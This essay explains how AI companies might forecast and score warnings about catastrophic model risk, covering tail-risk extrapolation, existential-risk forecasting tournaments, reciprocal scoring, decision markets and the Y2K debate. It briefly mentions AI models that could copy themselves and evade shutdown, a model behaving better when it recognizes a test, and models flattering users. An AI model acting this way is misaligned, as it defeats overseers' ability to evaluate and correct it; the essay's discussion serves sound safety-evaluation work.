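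Their method uses more information than whether each test query produced a harmful answer. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the researchers estimate the probability that each query would produce a harmful answer. It is often above zero even for queries that the model nearly always refuses. They then study how the highest probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for large *n*

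−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*⁻ᵏ

where *C* and *k* are constants that the researchers estimate from the ten riskiest test queries.

Suppose one test query in 100 has more than a 0.01% chance of producing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has more than a 0.1% chance. As *n* rises from 100 to 1,000, −ln *Q* falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in *n*, one query in 100,000 will have more than a 2% chance. A company could estimate this from 1,000 queries without seeing a harmful answer from any query that risky.

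Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using queries that sought instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, the average error was a factor of about 50, but many of the probabilities were so small that an error of this size would not matter in practice. For safety, a forecast that is too low is worse than one that is too high. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

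The main limitation is that the method assumes users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did. But attackers change their approach when something fails, and users find new purposes for a model. The researchers also checked forecasts over at most a 1,000-fold increase in the number of queries, whereas going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a million-fold increase.

Small risks per query add up quickly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses a formula for the chance that at least one of *n* queries exceeds a chosen danger level:

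1 − (share of queries below that level)ⁿ

If one query in 10,000 exceeds the level, the chance that at least one of 10,000 queries does so is 63%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that estimates from 30% of a set of 7,725 queries reliably predicted this chance for the other 70%. The jump in scale from testing to a real release is much larger.

Another approach is to change the model so that its worst behavior is easier to forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) repeatedly splits the training tasks into a small set for making the forecast and a large set that stands in for real use, and trains the model so that the forecast matches its behavior on the large set. This could make testing more informative, though the model may still fail often.

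These extrapolations give a company a useful baseline for its staff's forecasts. If the extrapolated figure is two users in a million getting a forbidden recipe and a tester predicts 50, the company can find out within weeks which estimate was closer. It won't learn from this how many of those users would go on to cause a disaster, or anything about dangers nobody wrote a test for.

### Taleb's objection about the size of the harm

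A forecast giving a "serious incident" a 1% chance gets the same score whether the incident affects 1,000 people or a billion. Nassim Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan*, has attacked superforecasting research on related grounds. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022), a reply by three researchers who work on superforecasting, quotes Taleb and his colleagues as calling it a "masquerade". Taleb and his colleagues argue that tournaments cannot show how likely harm is to exceed each possible size, which is what matters when a few extreme events cause most of the damage.

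A yes-or-no question can miss large differences in expected harm. Suppose every serious incident affects at least 1,000 people, and an incident ten times as large is a tenth as likely. If incidents can't affect more than 10,000 people, the average one affects about 2,600. If they can affect up to a billion, the average is about 13,800. A person could forecast the number of serious incidents perfectly without knowing which limit is correct. Counting past victims might not help either, because even if an incident can affect a billion people, there is a 59% chance that none of the first five affects more than 10,000.

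Tetlock and colleagues reply that the tournaments were never meant to measure such extremes. The sponsors wanted better answers to questions that would soon be resolved, and chose events that experts thought had a 10% to 90% chance. The researchers concede there are sound statistical reasons to expect their methods to help less as events become rarer, until the benefit approaches zero. Nobody knows how rare an event has to be before that happens.

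They counter that precaution also depends on probabilities. Taleb and colleagues accept that some claims of catastrophic risk are frivolous, and separating those from serious ones requires some judgment of how likely each is. Without that judgment, anyone with a frightening enough story could veto any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider.

Better forecasters could help with that sorting, though less than their tournament scores suggest. Tetlock and colleagues use hypothetical curves, based roughly on tournament data, to compare forecasters who catch half of the real threats. Superforecasters would raise false alarms on about 16% of harmless cases, and ordinary forecasters on 31%. If only 1% of suspected threats were real and the superforecasters kept their full advantage, about 97% of their alarms would still be false.

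Taleb's objection is a good reason to change the questions. Tetlock and colleagues themselves suggest asking for probabilities across the whole range of outcomes when extreme risks are the concern. For a safety log, this means asking how likely an incident is to affect more than 100 people, 1,000, 10,000 and so on up to the whole population. The company will be able to score forecasts about the smaller sizes often enough to expose someone who is careless or always alarmed. For the largest sizes, it will have to judge the reasons, because no record will show in time whether Nadia or Tom is right.

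## Whether accurate short-term forecasters judge catastrophic risk better

A company that gives extra weight to warnings from staff with good short-term forecasting records assumes that those staff also judge catastrophic risk better. Catastrophes are too rare to test this directly, but researchers can test whether accurate short-term forecasters share a distinctive view of long-term risk. They can also test whether people who disagree about catastrophic risk make different predictions about the next year. If they make the same predictions, nobody can use that year's events to judge whose view of the risk is more accurate.

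Suppose Nadia gives a model a 60% chance of passing a test this year and Tom gives it 20%. If the model passes, the result favors Nadia by three to one. If they had said 60% and 55%, a manager would learn almost nothing from the same result about whom to trust, even if the two disagreed widely about the risk of catastrophe.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest study of this kind, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts, mostly on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate change. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the setup in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

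Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. The institute then merged these teams into mixed ones. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their reasons at every stage, writing more than five million words. The institute paid prizes for comments that teammates found useful and set money aside to reward accuracy on the short-term questions in 2024 and 2030.

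The institute defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these final medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
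| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts and the forecasters both put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid strike, at about 0.004% by 2100, so the experts were not more alarmed about every risk. Unlike AI catastrophes, asteroid strikes have a base rate that anyone can look up.

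The selection of participants may have widened the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quoted its finding that about 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that takes AI risk seriously. But Karger recalled three superforecasters who declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, and their absence would have narrowed the gap by making the superforecasters look more worried than they were as a whole. The gap may also have narrowed if the most worried experts were too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend months forecasting them.

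Estimates this small also depend on how researchers ask for them. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in *x*") gave extinction a probability about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute expected a weaker effect on the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject. Still, a good record on events with a 10% to 90% chance doesn't show that someone can tell a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance.

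### How little the debate changed

Before the debate, the superforecasters' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.5% and the AI experts' was 6%. Afterwards the medians were 0.38% and 3%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times as high, down from twelve times.

Even this narrowing may not be due to persuasion. According to another reader's figures, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts' median could have changed because the group answering had changed. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, concluded that neither side had materially changed the other's views.

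The format was part of the problem. Participants complained that they had to wait a week or more for replies and argued with anonymous usernames in comment threads. The institute then ran a smaller project in which 22 people each spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on the question. The worried group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the skeptics put it at 0.1%. Karger thought the two groups came to understand each other's arguments well, but they barely converged.

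The institute also asked both groups which events by 2030 would change their minds. Learning the answer to the best question it found could be expected to narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point. One question was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The skeptics gave this about a 1% chance and said such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%.

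Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields. The worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction or another severe disaster within the next thousand years, and the skeptics gave 30%. Their estimates of the risk this century differed 250-fold, yet they expected similar things by 2030. Even a perfect record of their forecasts up to 2030 would therefore leave most of that disagreement in place.

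### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had settled. The institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published that September, and summarized the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

Superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be luck. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

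However, individual participants did not beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing changes or that the current trend continues. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no sign that even the median beat extending the trend. A company that scores its staff should log and score forecasts from both rules alongside those of its employees, and be slow to credit anyone who can't beat them.

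The two groups did differ on AI. Both underestimated its progress, and the superforecasters did so by more:

| Result that occurred | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
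| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, the ratios between the two columns would multiply to about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts' view of AI progress. But all four results reflect the same rapid improvement in language models. If they amount to one surprise of average size, the evidence favors the experts by only about 3 to 1.

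The experts' optimism made their forecasts about climate technology less accurate than the superforecasters'. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Different experts answered the climate and AI questions, but the pattern suggests that some of the experts' advantage on AI came from a general tendency to expect fast technological progress.

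The institute then compared each participant's accuracy on the settled questions with their estimates of risk by 2100. For every long-run risk it examined, the correlation was close to zero and not statistically significant. Weighting participants by short-term accuracy would therefore have changed the combined risk estimate very little.

Short-term skill may still help people judge catastrophic risk despite this result, because nobody knows which of the long-run estimates are right. The study could also have missed a weak correlation. Even with usable data from all 169 people, a correlation would have to reach about 0.15 to stand out from chance. Luck in the accuracy scores would also make a real correlation look smaller. If luck explained half the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.20 would appear as 0.14.

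The next large group of questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### Scoring people on how well they predict each other

The outcomes of forecasts for 2100 won't be known in time to score them, so the tournament used a substitute called reciprocal scoring. For each long-run risk, participants gave their own estimate, which earned no reward. They then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would estimate, and the institute rewarded them for coming close.

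The method relies on the other group being careful. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, argue that if you expect skilled people to research a question thoroughly, the best way to predict their answer is to do the same. But participants could also settle on a lazy answer. If three people win a prize only by giving the same estimate of deaths from pandemics over the next century, they can win by all writing zero or by all building a detailed model and writing 500 million. If everyone knows that one of the three will always do the work, the other two have to do it as well to match that person's estimate.

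Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the method on ten questions that settled within four weeks, about subjects such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They randomly divided 1,284 people into three groups. In one group, the people closest to the truth won prizes. In another, the prizes went to the people closest to a panel of superforecasters, and in the third to people drawn at random. The table shows median errors on a standardized scale, where lower is better:

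| Prizes went to | Error of the central forecast | Error across the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| The people closest to the truth | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| The people closest to superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| People drawn at random | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Predicting the superforecasters' answers worked as well as predicting the truth on the main measure, and slightly less well on the second. But the superforecasters were good at these questions, with an error of −0.87 on the main measure, so their answers were close to the truth. People dispute whether their answers are also close to the truth on human extinction.

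In the tournament, participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower risk estimates. Among the superforecasters, the best fifth at this task gave a median estimate of 0.088% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Among the AI experts, the best fifth gave a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts.

If people who predict others well also predict catastrophes well, these results support the lower estimates. But the best fifth of the AI experts was only five people. The superforecasters' higher scores came from predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they had discussed forecasts with for years. They were no better than the experts at predicting the experts' answers. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, which puts anyone with unusual views at a disadvantage. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues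 found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was, but this doesn't show that they were wrong about AI.

Reciprocal scoring has a more serious flaw for safety warnings, because it rewards people for ignoring what only they know. Suppose an engineer has read a log that nobody else has seen. She believes the risk is *t* and expects her colleagues to say *g*. If she gives weight α to stating the truth and weight π to winning the prize, and both penalties grow with the square of the error, her best answer is

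(α*t* + π*g*)/(α + π)

If *t* is 10%, *g* is 1% and the weights are equal, she writes 5.5%. If she cares only about the prize, she writes 1%, and her forecast no longer reflects what she discovered.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues suggest using large teams, so that someone on the other side will probably find the same information. If each person independently has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that everyone misses it is 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰) on a team of 50, but 53% on a safety team of six.

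A company can still learn something by asking staff for both their own forecast and their prediction of their colleagues' forecasts, as the tournament did. If a tester says 10% and correctly predicts that her colleagues will say 1%, she knows she disagrees with them and may know why. If she expects them to say 10% too, but they say 1%, someone should find out what each side has missed. The company should log her own 10% unchanged, and the weight it gives her warnings should not depend on how well she predicted her colleagues' answers.

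### Later forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI since the tournament, though not on every question. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. Its second survey had 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025).

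In late 2025 the panel forecast the best AI score on the hard problems of a programming test called LiveCodeBench Pro. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems at the time, so the record score meant solving five, and that earlier models had together solved three. The forecast was still far too low. Experts and superforecasters gave similar answers on most questions, but where they differed, the experts usually expected more progress.

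In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI solved one in 2026, as Alexander noted in his essay on AI forecasting. One success doesn't prove that 60% was too low, but it came 14 years before the deadline.

One of the panel's questions also shows how easily people confuse predicting opinions with predicting events. It asked what share of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute presented the answers as the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid progress, an error that *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s …* (2025) criticized. If someone is certain that 70% of panelists will choose "moderate", the chance that most will choose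 it is 100%, not 70%. The institute corrected its report, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

The 421 people whose forecasts for 2025 Epoch AI reviewed were much more worried than the superforecasters. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Their median forecasts were nearly exact on two of five AI tests, too high on one and too low on two:

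| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (finding security flaws) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

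The survey's respondents did not simply exaggerate AI progress, and they underestimated revenue by almost half. It would be unfair to call them better forecasters than the tournament's participants, who had to forecast up to three years ahead and did so before ChatGPT existed. Within the survey, people who expected such AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. As in the tournament, accuracy on short-term questions did little to show whose long-term view was right.

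AI also surprised biology experts in their own field. The Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* in July 2025. Epoch AI describes a study from that year in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI models could help people carry out dangerous biological work. Many respondents to Epoch AI's own survey also did not expect models to give non-experts meaningful help in creating biological or chemical threats, but Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5.2 probably can. Such errors are more worrying than wrong benchmark forecasts because they concern a capability that could contribute directly to a catastrophe.

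### Two readings of the superforecasters' record

People who trust the superforecasters' low estimates can cite a record of accuracy tested over years. The AI experts have no comparable record, and some probably chose their field because they were already worried about AI. Across all 38 settled questions, the experts were no more accurate than the superforecasters, and they were less accurate on climate technology. Someone who expects every technology to advance quickly will sometimes be right about AI progress without understanding AI's dangers.

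The opposing view is that the superforecasters earned their record on elections, wars and prices, where the near future usually resembles the recent past. That assumption was wrong for AI. They gave the four AI results an average probability of 9.7%, while the experts gave them 24.6%. Metaculus users, who also have a good record, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1.9%, according to Hadshar, five times the superforecasters' figure.

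The superforecasters' errors about AI progress justify raising their risk estimates, but only so far. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labor, or had changed the economy just as profoundly. The medians for extinction by 2100 came from 78 superforecasters and just over 20 AI experts:

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
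|---|---|---|
| Without the assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| If such AI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

Even if the superforecasters were completely wrong to doubt that such AI would arrive by 2070, correcting that error would raise their estimate to only about 1%, and the experts' estimate would still be six times as high. (Both groups might give higher estimates if they expected such AI by 2030, because there would be less time to prepare.) They would still disagree about whether very capable AI would kill people, and scores on mathematics tests provide little evidence about that.

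A company should therefore ask its staff what a model will be able to do and by when, and ask separately how likely a disaster is if the model has those capabilities. Track records are a good basis for weighting the capability forecasts, because those can be checked against what happens, but a weak basis for choosing between a 1% and a 6% chance of disaster.

Karger advises trying both groups' numbers to see whether the decision changes. Rodriguez and Harris mention a study by Matt Clancy of whether scientific progress is worth its risks, in which the choice of group greatly changed the results. The choice matters less for some decisions. The institute asked tournament participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent different catastrophes. Superforecasters and experts both gave the largest share to AI.

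## Warnings that prevent the harm they predict

An engineer at the invented company gives a new model a 40% chance of causing serious harm within three months if the company ships it as trained. A colleague gives it 5%. The company heeds the engineer and retrains the model, and nothing goes wrong. If the company scores both logged forecasts against that outcome, the engineer gets a Brier score of 0.16 and the colleague gets a better one, 0.0025, so the engineer loses standing for giving a useful warning.

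Suppose the engineer's 40% forecast was exactly right and retraining removes the danger. Each time the company ships such a model anyway, she can expect her squared error to be 0.1225 lower than that of her colleague, who forecast 5%, but each time it retrains, hers is 0.1575 higher. If the company retrains in response to more than about 44% of her warnings, the colleague can expect to end up with the better record.

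### What voided forecasts leave out

The simplest remedy is a conditional forecast, like Ines's for update 41, which is void if the company changes the model. The engineer's score then doesn't suffer when the company listens to her, but if it always listens, she never builds a record.

The forecasts that do get scored are a biased sample. Suppose a staff member warns about 20 models, giving each a 40% chance of causing harm. The real chance is 70% for ten of them and 10% for the other ten. She can't tell the two groups apart, so 40% is the right forecast for each model. The company investigates, identifies the ten dangerous models and retrains them. It ships the other ten, and one causes harm.

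Her record now consists of ten forecasts of 40%, only one of which came true. Her Brier score is 0.18, while the colleague who said 5% every time gets a better 0.09. If the company had shipped all 20 models, she would have scored about 0.24 and the colleague 0.36. The better the company is at finding the real dangers, the more alarmist she looks. A manager would be wrong to correct her next 40% down to 10%, because 10% is the rate of harm among models that an investigation had already cleared.

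### Forecasts that reflect the reasons for a decision

Conditional forecasts can also mislead a company about what to do, even when they are accurate. Suppose the company may delay a release by a month for extra safety work, which would halve the risk. Before deciding, managers will see a confidential test result:

| Test result | Chance of this result | Risk without a delay | Risk with a delay |
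|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 20% | 30% | 15% |
| Good | 80% | 4% | 2% |

The managers will delay only if the test result is bad, so a delay would be a sign of higher risk. Staff who haven't seen the result should therefore forecast a 15% risk if the company delays and 4% if it doesn't. Both numbers are correct, but anyone who reads them as advice will wrongly conclude that delaying nearly quadruples the risk.

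In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight makes this objection to futarchy, Robin Hanson's proposal to make decisions with conditional prediction markets. One example is the risk of nuclear war if President Trump ordered a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Traders would consider the danger of the no-fly zone itself, but they would also take the order as a sign that he was in a mood to take other risks.

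Letting the market make the decision doesn't necessarily help. Dynomight imagines two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organizer will flip whichever coin has the higher price and void all bets on the other. A is the better choice, but traders should pay more for B, because if they find out before the close that B always lands tails, its price will fall and they will get their money back.

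A user of the play-money site Manifold ran this market, and the truth about coin B was due to be revealed 24 hours before it closed. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that traders bid coin B up to 90%, but argues that real decisions seldom come with exactly known odds and a scheduled revelation.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that such prices are badly biased, but says the bias arises only when new information comes out between the pricing and the decision. He would allow trading by people who know what the decision-maker knows, and announce the decision just before making it. In the delay example, managers could show staff the test result first. If it was bad, staff would forecast 30% without a delay and 15% with one, which is the comparison the managers need. This is good practice, but harder to follow when the evidence is confidential or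 keeps arriving until launch day.

### Why honest forecasts need some randomness

When forecasts determine the decision, voiding can also reward lies. Suppose the company pays people for improving on the group's forecast and always picks the option with the lower forecast risk. The group puts the risk at 5% for shipping the model and 10% for retraining it, since retraining can introduce new faults. The engineer agrees about retraining but believes shipping carries a 40% risk.

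If she says so, the company retrains. Her forecast about shipping is then void, and she earns nothing for repeating the group's view of retraining. If she instead claims that retraining carries a 50% risk, the company ships, and she can expect to gain 0.1225 for her more accurate forecast of the danger. Her best strategy is therefore to get the company to ship, despite the harm she foresees. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) work through the same problem in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, using a company that must choose between solar and wind power.

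A decision market combines a forecast for each option with a rule for choosing among the options. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, proved that scores can make honesty the single best strategy only if every option has some chance of being chosen, whatever people forecast. If the company is certain not to ship, nobody can check a forecast of the harm that shipping would cause. An engineer who puts the chance of harm at 40% and one who puts it at 5% then expect the same payment for any given answer, so no scoring rule can make both prefer to report what they believe.

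If every option does have a chance, a simple decision scoring rule works. The company divides the ordinary score for the option it takes by the probability it had of taking that option, *d*ₐ. The expected total is then

Σ *d*ₐ × (1/*d*ₐ) × (expected score for option *a*) = Σ (expected score for option *a*)

The probabilities cancel, so a forecaster who cares only about the average score gains nothing by influencing the choice.

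Suppose the company ships a random 1% of the models the engineer warns about and retrains the rest. When it ships one, it multiplies her score by 100. She gains about 54 points over the colleague if harm follows and loses about 16 if it doesn't. As the chance of shipping approaches zero, these swings grow without limit.

Few organizations would accept such randomizing for safety decisions. Each warning would carry an extra 0.4% chance of serious harm (1% × 40%), purely to score forecasts. By the earlier formula, it takes about 31 settled forecasts to tell a correct 40% forecast from a 5% one. With only 1% of warnings settled this way, the company would need about 3,100 warnings. Chen and colleagues call such randomizing "simply not credible behavior" even for an ordinary hiring decision, where the manager would sometimes have to take the slower candidate.

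Hanson suggests a less burdensome version in *Decision Selection Bias*, randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes an organization would otherwise have accepted. An AI company could safely hold back one in 20 of the releases it had approved. The company would learn what it loses by delaying a release, but nothing about the models it considered too dangerous to ship.

Another option is to ask one expert for a recommendation and pay them according to how well the chosen action turns out. The 2014 paper shows that this can work without randomness. But if the engineer recommends retraining and all goes well, nobody learns whether the original model was dangerous, so the payment is little help in deciding how much weight to give her next warning.

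*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes asking forecasters to predict a proxy, a related quantity that can be observed, so that the decision-maker can simply choose the best option. For a safety warning, the proxy should be something the company can measure whether or not it ships the model.

### Finding out what would have happened

Testing the unrepaired model in isolation is usually the best proxy for the outcome the warning prevented. The company keeps a copy of the model as trained and runs it on realistic tasks, cut off from users and live systems. Suppose the engineer's 40% forecast combines an 80% chance that the model deletes files it should keep with a 50% chance that this would cause serious harm. The test can show whether the model deletes the files, even if the company has already decided to retrain it, but not whether serious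 harm would have followed, because that depends on what users would have trusted the model with. A model that recognizes the test may also behave better than it would in real use. The engineer should record her forecast before the test, and the company should schedule the test in advance, because a busy team will see little reason to study a model it has discarded.

A staged release comes closer to real conditions. The company gives the disputed version to a random 1% of users and compares them with the rest. This provides the randomness the theory requires but exposes far fewer people. With a million users, the test group has 10,000. A fault that harms one user in 1,000 would harm about ten of them, enough to notice. A fault that harms one in 100,000 would probably harm nobody in the group, though a full release would harm about ten people. A short trial would also miss harms that develop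 slowly. Even 1% of users is too many if the warning is that the model will help someone build a weapon.

If the dispute is about a training choice, the company can train models both ways and compare them. For example, it could train some small models with user ratings and others without, keep everything else the same, and measure how often each model flatters people. This isolates the effect of the choice, which a conditional forecast may not do. But results vary from run to run. If the flattery rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 4.2 points, so a 5-point gap is weak evidence that the choice matters. Averaging four runs of each kind would halve the standard deviation of the difference to 2.1 points. Companies can rarely afford eight full-size runs, and some problems may appear only in large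 models.

When none of these is possible, a panel can estimate afterward how likely the harm was, and the company can score each forecast by its squared distance from that estimate. The engineer's 40% beats the colleague's 5% if the panel's estimate is above the midpoint, 22.5%, so the estimate doesn't need to be precise to show who was closer.

The panel's weakness is that it produces another opinion. Its members may know that nothing went wrong, which can cause hindsight bias, and staff may learn to predict the panel's judgment instead of the danger. The company should show members only evidence from before the decision and hide who made each forecast. It can also mix in old cases where it shipped the model, without revealing what happened, and score the panel on those. This check is imperfect because the models a company ships are mostly those it found less worrying.

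### The year 2000 computer problem

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Experts warned of widespread failures, and organizations worldwide spent an estimated $300 billion to $500 billion on preparations, according to Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste?* January 1, 2000 passed with only minor problems. IT World Canada reported that IT managers were praised for the smooth transition but also criticized for exaggerating the threat, and that some executives were questioning the cost.

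*The Y2K scare*, by the economist Quiggin (2005), argues that most of the money spent on Y2K repairs was wasted. Italy began its official effort only in February 1999, and many small businesses and schools did little, yet few had trouble. Quiggin also cites the consultancy Gartner's forecast that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, which implies about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody reported a critical failure in 1999, the best estimate for 2000 was zero, even without more repairs. He thinks most organizations could have fixed faults as they appeared.

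The computer scientist Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, argues that Y2K repairs prevented thousands of failures. When a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers forward to January 1, 2000, the computers shut the reactor down. Engineers missed some faults that did damage, including one in a program used in nine British hospitals, which miscalculated women's ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. Thomas says countries that started late benefited from suppliers' corrections and from tools that cut the cost of repairs from dollars to pennies per line of code. Italy also did more than its reputation suggests, spending about $2.5 billion in 1999, or half as much per telephone line as the United States.

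The dispute persists partly because a quiet New Year could mean either that the repairs worked or that the danger was small. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) compares firms that did little to people whose uninsured houses didn't burn down. One surviving house is almost no evidence about the risk of fire, but if thousands survive, fires are probably rare. The experience of unprepared countries and firms therefore supports Quiggin's view. It is unclear how strongly, because they weren't a random sample. They may have depended less on computers, and they benefited from repairs that others had made.

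Nobody collected good data on Y2K failures either. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, noted that companies and countries had no incentive to disclose problems. Thirty-two countries officially reported none, although reliable news services had described incidents in many of them.

Most of those who judged the effort had already taken a side. The Senate committee, which concluded that the spending was justified, had spent two years urging people to prepare. Thomas had led the consulting firm Deloitte's international work on the problem, and Quiggin had published skeptical articles in 1999. Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) reported a House subcommittee chairman's argument that federal agencies hadn't wasted their money, because private firms had spent heavily too and their boards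 would not have permitted waste. But Quiggin points out that firms had their own reason to overspend, since doing too little risked lawsuits and a firm that did too much could credit its repairs for the lack of trouble.

Tests of whole groups of unrepaired devices give the best evidence, since a list of striking failures doesn't show how common failures were. According to a report that Thomas quotes, the food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 83 used dates and roughly three of those had faults. Forecasters had expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips (small processors built into other equipment) to fail, but the Senate committee reports that testing in late 1999 pointed to a rate of 0.001%. That forecast was far too high, even though the warnings about some reactors and hospital software were right.

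Failure rates alone can't show whether the spending was worthwhile, because three faulty controllers might stop a factory for a week or take someone ten minutes to fix. If governments had tested a random sample of unrepaired systems and recorded how long each took to fix, Quiggin and Thomas would have had much less to disagree about.

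## Deciding on a warning without silencing the people who give it

Once a manager has a probability of harm, the usual way to decide whether to hold the release is the cost-loss rule. Let *p* be the probability of harm, *C* the cost of delaying and *L* the loss that the delay would avoid. Launching now costs *p* × *L* on average, so delaying is cheaper when

*p* > *C*/*L*

Take the new risk that Ana, Ben and Cleo put at 10%, 80% and 5%. Suppose the harm would cost $20 million, and a delay long enough to remove the danger costs $3 million. The threshold is then 3/20, or 15%. Three ways of combining their forecasts give these results:

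| Combined forecast | Expected loss from launching | Cost of delaying | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% (simple average) | $6.4 million | $3 million | Delay |
| 21% (halfway) | $4.2 million | $3 million | Delay |
| 10% (Ana alone) | $2 million | $3 million | Launch |

All three rows use the same people's forecasts, so whether the company launches depends on how it weights them. The company should therefore choose its weighting rule before anyone sees the numbers. Otherwise, a manager who wants to launch can pick the rule that gives 10%.

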